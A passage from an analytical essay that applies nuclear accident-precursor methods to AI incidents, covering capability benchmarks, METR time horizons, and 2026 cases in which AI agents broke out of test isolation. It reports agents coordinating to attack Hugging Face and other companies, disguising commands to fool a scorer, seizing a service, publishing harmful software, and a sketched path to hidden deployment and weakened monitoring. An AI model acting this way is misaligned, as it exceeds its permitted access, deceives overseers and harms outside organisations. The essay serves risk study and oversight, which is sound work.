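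The ratings also show in more detail what benchmarks measure. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish moderate ability from high ability.

Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the ratings to predict whether a system would answer a single question correctly. They measured the model's accuracy in two ways. The first is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the system got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The second is calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the share of questions the system got right.

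| What the model had to predict | Ranks a success above a failure | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

*ADeLe*, an account of the method by Microsoft, which helped develop it, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for systems such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure probably comes from the two systems' ranking scores on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. Their scores on new tasks are 0.85 and 0.84.

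The last row of the table is the relevant one for dangerous tasks. Few people have tested AI systems on carrying out real attacks, so a predictor would have to extrapolate from other kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues think accuracy falls mainly because their questions cover too few combinations of demands, and that a more varied collection would raise it again. That is plausible, but they have not shown it. Their collection also has few tasks in which an AI system acts as an agent, and the most capable system they tested was OpenAI's o1, which much stronger systems have since replaced.

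A calibration error of 0.04 hardly matters for a step that an AI system completes half the time. But if the true chance is 2%, the same error could produce an estimate of 6%, which would triple the score of any incident that still needed that step. Precursor analysis deals largely in small probabilities, so an average error measured over ordinary questions is a poor guide to the accuracy of its scores.

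#### Measuring tasks in hours

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to understand. It rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that it completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as

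horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. Such a system fails at half of 12-hour tasks, and people who need it to work nearly every time can rely on it only for tasks that take minutes.

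METR estimated a time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares this with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks and few of them were long. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally.

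METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about a step that involves choosing a target or deciding whether a plan is working.

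Two outside analyses suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, allows for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. This changed the doubling time of the horizon by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

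Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time tasks take people. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

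The ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 12, which is no worse than the factor of 20 for the Duane Arnold storm. The bigger problem is that hours measure how much work a task takes, not how dangerous it is. An agent can delete a company's records with one command that would take a person a few seconds, while a task that would take a person a working week, such as building a spreadsheet, can be harmless.

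### What is missing from both

| Function | Benchmark suite | Theory of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the end state | No. A full score is not an accident. | No. It predicts success at harmless and harmful tasks alike. |
| Decide which events count | No. A cut-off score picks out an AI system, not an event. | In part. Success far above a system's known abilities is a reason to investigate. |
| Order events by closeness | No. It orders AI systems. | No. It orders tasks by difficulty. |
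| Give a common unit | Only within one benchmark. | Yes, but a unit of ability or difficulty, not of risk. |
| Allow adding up | No. | No. Ten one-hour tasks are not equivalent to one ten-hour task. |
| Show which safeguards remained | No. | In part. It could predict whether a system can get past a safeguard that someone has already listed. |

Better measurement would improve some of these answers, but even a theory that perfectly predicted performance on every task would leave most of the table unchanged, because the missing information is about how the tasks fit together.

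Murray and colleagues' cyber models use different rules for combining the techniques that make up a step. Suppose a step has two techniques, and an attacker with an AI system succeeds at each 30% of the time, independently. If the attacker needs both, the chance of completing the step is 9%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 51%. If either is enough but there is time for only one, it is 30%. The chance varies by almost a factor of six, although the attacker's abilities are the same in all three cases. In a plant model, the success criteria determine which rule applies.

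Someone also has to find the combinations of tasks that could cause harm. If an AI system can do 20 tasks well, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of them, and more than 1.8 million if the order counts. Nearly all of these sequences are ordinary work, and the harmful ones often use the same abilities. A system that can copy files, encrypt them and send a message could run a company's backups or hold its data to ransom. Which of these it is doing depends on who owns the files and whether they agreed, not on the system's abilities.

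Safeguards are mostly outside the AI system too. In the invented example of a developer's filter that stopped working for 30 days, the AI system's benchmark scores and time horizon would not have changed. A theory of capability could help an analyst estimate how likely attackers were to get past a working filter. But the analyst would need a description of the safeguards and a record of their condition to find out that the filter was off and what else could still have stopped an attack.

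### When one ability is the bottleneck

None of this would matter much if every route to a harm passed through one very difficult step. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker completes that step, and *R* the chance of everything else that has to happen. Then

P(harm) = *p* × *R*

If *R* stays the same, doubling *p* doubles the risk. A good test of *p* would then measure closeness to harm, and it could show that a new AI system had doubled the risk even if nobody knew *R*.

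The water level in a reactor is a measure of this kind. It falls when the cooling fails, whichever pump or valve was responsible. An operator with a working gauge can see, without an event tree, how close the fuel is to being uncovered. The gauge is useful because, for physical reasons, so many different failures have the same effect.

Some AI researchers already look for bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real incidents to choose representative cyberattacks and asked experts which steps were bottlenecks. They defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and measured how far AI reduced the resources those steps needed. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but one attack could have several bottlenecks, so testing one would not by itself measure closeness.

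Biology may offer a better candidate. Righetti and Halstead, whose work Murray and colleagues also describe, estimate how much the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if AI let more science students make a virus as complex as influenza. An uplift trial of that one step would be very informative if few people can make such a virus today, and if causing an epidemic requires making one or getting someone else to make it.

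Even a real bottleneck may not remain one. In the invented attack, the fifth step was the hardest, with a 10% chance of success. If an AI system raised that to 80%, the chance of a complete attack would rise eightfold, and the third and fourth steps, at 20% each, would become the hardest. Progress on those two could then multiply the risk by up to another 25 times, and a test of the fifth step would not measure any of that increase. The test could start to miss increases in risk sooner if the system also improved at the other steps while improving at the fifth, since *R* would then rise along with *p*.

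A way around the step would also weaken the test. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of buying what the fifth step produces, whether or not they can make it themselves. Without AI, they have a 10% chance of making it, so their chance of getting past the step is 55%. If AI raises their chance of making it to 80%, their chance of getting past the step rises to 90%, and the risk rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of eight. To show that a step is a bottleneck, analysts therefore have to look for other routes and check that the remaining steps are not changing, which takes at least a rough risk model. After that, they can use the test alone for as long as the findings hold.

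Developers can draw a firmer conclusion when an AI system fails a test than when it passes. If the system cannot help with a step that every attacker finds nearly impossible, its skill at the other steps adds little risk, because the attack as a whole remains very unlikely to succeed. This argument requires that testers got the system's best performance, which is harder to ensure if the system can recognise a test. If the system passes, the argument no longer applies, and the developer has to show that something else on the route would stop an attack.

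## What is lost when AI events cannot be scored

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Both companies published long accounts, so analysts have far more information about these incidents than about most AI incidents. This makes them a good way to test how far the nuclear procedure can go without a plant model.

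### The incidents

OpenAI was running several AI systems through ExploitGym, a set of difficult security tasks, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past the isolation in July and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research system OpenAI did not intend to release.

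OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer.

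OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In each, the instructions told Claude, Anthropic's AI system, that it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software into a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. An internal research system broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

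### The nuclear questions in order

An ASP analyst starts with a fixed end state. If the end state here is unauthorised access to an outside company's systems, all these incidents reached it and each scores 1. To treat them as precursors, an analyst has to choose a worse end state. One candidate is a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running without its developer's knowledge or permission. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Nobody has the authority to choose among these for the whole industry, so an analyst of AI incidents has no fixed end state to start from.

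The initiating event is easier to identify. At OpenAI, a good candidate is giving an agent a task it cannot solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI system, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. OpenAI could count how often it sets such tasks, much as a plant counts losses of outside power.

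Anthropic's open connection is more like a broken diesel generator than a storm, because it was a fault that went unnoticed. The incidents it allowed ran from January until Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. An analyst would want to know how many runs took place with the connection open, but Anthropic gives a different count, the number of runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access.

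Both companies say a good deal about their safeguards.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Missing by mistake |
| Protections used in public products | Left off for the tests | Left off for the tests |
| Live monitoring of the agents | Not running on these tests | Not in place |
| The AI system's own training | Failed in about 700 agents, though others refused to join | Failed, except that one system eventually stopped |
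| Defences of outsiders | Hugging Face found the intrusion after it happened | Two companies noticed nothing; the library removed the software after about an hour |
| Staff stopping the tests | Worked, after the intrusion | Worked, after the intrusions |

An accurate record of what the agents had done was one of the most important remaining safeguards against a rogue deployment at OpenAI. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. Every case it saw was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than the staff, but the same tricks would have misled a person reading the record.

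The last question is how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. ASP analysts give equipment that worked during an event its ordinary chance of failing. Anthropic had a way to measure that chance for AI systems that is impossible at a reactor: it reran them from a point midway through an incident. The internal research system had stopped its attack in the original incident, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic had cited the stop in July as a reason for cautious optimism, but in September it said the stop might have been luck.

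Anthropic also simulated the kind of situation Mythos 5 had faced. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer systems did so in about 30%. The newer systems did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the 30% figure applies to real use.

These numbers describe how the incidents began, but there are none for the steps that would have had to follow for a more serious outcome. By 19 July the agents at OpenAI had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Nobody knows how likely such agents would be to stay hidden for a month, or to survive a determined search, because nobody has counted attempts.

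### Two analysts and two rankings

Suppose two analysts accept every fact in the companies' accounts but have different threat models. Analyst A worries about agents that stay hidden inside their developer's systems for a month. Analyst B worries about harmful software reaching 10,000 outside computers. Each estimates the probability of the steps that remained after the OpenAI incident and after the Mythos 5 incident. The probabilities in this example are invented.

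| Analyst | OpenAI | Mythos 5 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ | OpenAI |
| B | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ | Mythos 5 |

For analyst A, OpenAI's agents only had to escape notice and then survive a search, whereas Mythos 5 would first have had to get into Anthropic's internal systems, which the test environment could not reach. For analyst B, Mythos 5 had already published its software, so the library only had to leave it up and many people had to install it, while OpenAI's agents would have had to start spreading software, get past Hugging Face's defences and reach enough users.

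More facts about the incidents would not settle this disagreement. Anthropic changed its own emphasis for a similar reason, first judging the harm done and later what the behaviour might lead to. In July it described Opus 4.7's theft of data as the most serious impact. In September it was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had carried on despite strong evidence that its surroundings were real.

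Outside experts disagreed more sharply. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had cheated at a task it was given, not run amok. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, called the same incident more of a containment story than an attacker story. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

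Her figure resembles a score, but it is unclear what it measures. As a probability of takeover, it would be above 0.5. It could also mean half the orders of magnitude between the risk from an ordinary case of cheating and certainty. If ordinary cheating had a one in 100 million chance of leading to takeover, the halfway point would be one in 10,000. Cotra probably meant neither, since she was comparing the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. After readers asked questions, she added the path she had in mind, in which agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, draw in newer systems, weaken the monitoring, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. That path is one branch of an event tree, without probabilities, and a critic can learn much more from it than from the percentage.

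### What else goes missing

Without an agreed way to rank events, people also have no agreed way to dismiss harmless ones. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and included 18 in its catalogue after what it calls a quick and ad hoc review. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but another reviewer might have chosen a different 18.

OpenAI had to make the same kind of judgement under pressure. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents exchanging messages during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken over the service they were using. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. The Hatch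 plant had a 14-day limit for running without its disabled cooling system, but OpenAI's staff had no comparable rule for how long a test could safely continue with one layer of isolation gone.

Events cannot be added up across companies because nobody has settled what to count. OpenAI's case could be counted as one incident or as about 700 agents. Anthropic's four incidents could be counted as seven test runs, since four of the runs attacked the same company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. A plain count would also make companies that disclose more look worse. Of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from Anthropic's published descriptions of its AI systems and three from an OpenAI blog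 post. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The same problem affects trends. A graph of disclosed incidents would jump in July 2026, partly because one company's disclosure prompted another to look for its own incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is good evidence about the period the scan covered, but other companies have not published comparable searches.

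It is also hard to measure how much a safeguard helped. Anthropic tested its current protections on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set would have blocked all three, and another would have blocked two. A third set, which reads an AI system's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. With only three cases, a safeguard that catches two could have a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

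OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it used the instructions and software that surround its public product. How much this reduces the risk of an incident depends on the other steps that lead to one. Suppose a test launches 20,000 agents, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of starting a message board that others then join. About 20 agents would start one, so at least one board is almost certain. If the safeguard makes each agent 100 times less likely to do so, the expected number falls to 0.2, but the chance of at least one board is still about 18%, which is only 5.5 times lower than before. At Duane Arnold, Hunter could calculate the value of the portable equipment directly by removing it from the plant model.

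The ASP programme also learned from the events its models could not handle, which it listed as impractical to analyse. AI companies notice surprises too. Anthropic says its tests had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, and it has now added one. But without a written model of the paths to harm, nobody can count the incidents that fell outside it or tell whether their number is falling. One missing path may be enough to defeat a sensible plan. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* points out that the lesson from OpenAI's case was to control what agents can reach, but the 15 computers that installed Mythos 5's software fetched it themselves, without Mythos 5 reaching for them.

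### Databases, tiers and thresholds

The most common substitute for a precursor score is a severity rating. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten types of harm. A language model sorts the reports, and the MIT AI Risk Repository uses the results to track trends such as a growing share of fraud and scams. The ratings measure the harm an incident caused, so the Waterford fire, which destroyed equipment, might well have outranked an undetected fault that disabled a diesel generator for three months.

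The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it could have. An automatically generated label in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies Anthropic's case as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential". The rule is clear, but it does not distinguish a hazard that nearly became a disaster from one that never could have.

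METR's catalogue comes closer to measuring what the NRC measures. It grades each case for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, from routine limits up to an active investigation or shutdown. METR also marks the cases that approached what a minimal rogue deployment would have required. This gives a rough ranking of how close cases came to one end state. However, an AI system judged each case's place within its tier, and many of the public descriptions are very short.

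When developers rely on capability thresholds, they and their reviewers must judge how much an incident, or the lack of one, should change their minds. In a March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. That is weak evidence about rare events, because even eight weeks without a single incident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of nearly 20 a year. An early version of Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not find out until August.

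Expert reviewers can disagree with a developer even when they see private material. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its AI systems automating research was very low, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The NRC and NextEra traced their disagreement to a diesel's failure rate, but without a shared model, a developer and its reviewers cannot trace theirs to a particular number.

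Outside investigations of single incidents are the best source of information on which safeguards remained. Their limits come mostly from the terms of access. OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation and could remove private information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The scope ended on 13 July, so it left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research cluster, which matters most to an analyst worried about a rogue deployment. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader and includes access to staff and at least eight weeks of work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and give independent researchers enough access to find out how training produced the behaviour.

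| Substitute | Functions it performs | Functions it performs in part |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and severity scales | Decide which events count | Common unit (of harm done); adding up (counts only) |
| METR's tiers | None fully | End state; which events count; order by closeness; safeguards that remained |
| Reporting laws | Decide which events count | Adding up (totals only) |
| Capability thresholds | None for events | End state, where a framework names an outcome |
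| Expert investigations | Show which safeguards remained | Order by closeness |

None of them gives a common unit of risk. Using several together would cover more of the functions if they all used the same end state and the same set of events.

### What the law makes companies report

The nuclear programme could rely on its set of events because the law required plants to report them. Sattison describes a standard report with detailed guidelines, severe penalties for withholding one, and NRC inspectors stationed permanently at every plant, who would easily notice if a report were missing. He calls compliance "virtually absolute". Plants must report failures of safety functions whether or not anyone was harmed.

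California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has created a similar reporting channel. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals in a yearly report. Examples of such incidents in AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* include harms from unauthorised access to an AI system's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and from loss of control of an agent. If the duty covers mainly harms of this kind, many near misses will go unreported. Anonymised totals will also make it hard for outsiders to reconstruct and score a single event.

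The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose systems to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the 2026 incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their systems internally. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

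Exempting research from reporting would leave a large gap in a set of precursors. Developers test their most capable systems internally, often with protections turned off, and all the incidents in the two companies' summer disclosures happened in such tests. The exemption would be like excusing a nuclear plant from reporting faults that its staff found during maintenance.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. A government could therefore require reports of a few clearly defined events, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, and accept voluntary reports of the rest. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that fields such as aviation use records of accidents and near misses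 to review single cases and to find patterns. AI developers could do both before anyone can score AI events.

### Whether a rough score would do harm

Some people would rather have no score than a bad one. An AI score of 10⁻³ would look the same as an NRC score of 10⁻³, even though the AI score would rest largely on opinion and the NRC score partly on data from thousands of diesel generator starts. Jackson and colleagues say that current methods cannot handle the number of variables in AI risk or the interactions between them. People also repeat numbers without their caveats, as they did with Cotra's percentage.

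A low score can hide an important event, as with the failed shutdown at Browns Ferry in 1980. An AI incident that followed a sequence of events missing from the risk model might get a low score or none, and people might then stop worrying about it. Companies would also have a reason to argue for lower scores, and there would be few records that could prove them wrong.

People can also act without a score. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn partly from arms control, that treats some risks as intolerable and prohibits them outright. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and OpenAI paused part of its training. Neither company needed a probability to make its decision. Such a rule works well for an obvious breach, but it helps less with an event like the alert of 27 June, which looked minor until later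 events showed otherwise.

The best reply to the critics is that the ASP programme improved its poor early models by using them. It also found ways to limit the harm from unreliable estimates. The reports for 1984 to 1986 sorted precursors into bands, each covering a factor of ten, instead of giving an average frequency of core damage. The programme later listed the events that were impractical to analyse, which kept them visible. It initially skipped the events of 1982 and 1983, but could analyse them between 1994 and 1997 because the plants had filed their reports at the time.

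This history is a better reply to the worry about hidden events than to the worry about false precision. Nuclear analysts could correct their early mistakes because comparable reports kept arriving from plants that changed slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their safeguards within weeks of the incidents, and much of what outsiders know comes from what the companies chose to publish. A single published figure for the Hugging Face incident would therefore be hard to defend or correct. A wide range for a named end state, with the remaining steps to it listed, would be easier to defend, as long as nobody used it to show that an AI system was safe.

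The procedure can be useful even if its numbers are poor. Before being reassured by the internal research system's decision to stop, an analyst trained in the ASP method would have asked how often the system would stop in the same situation.
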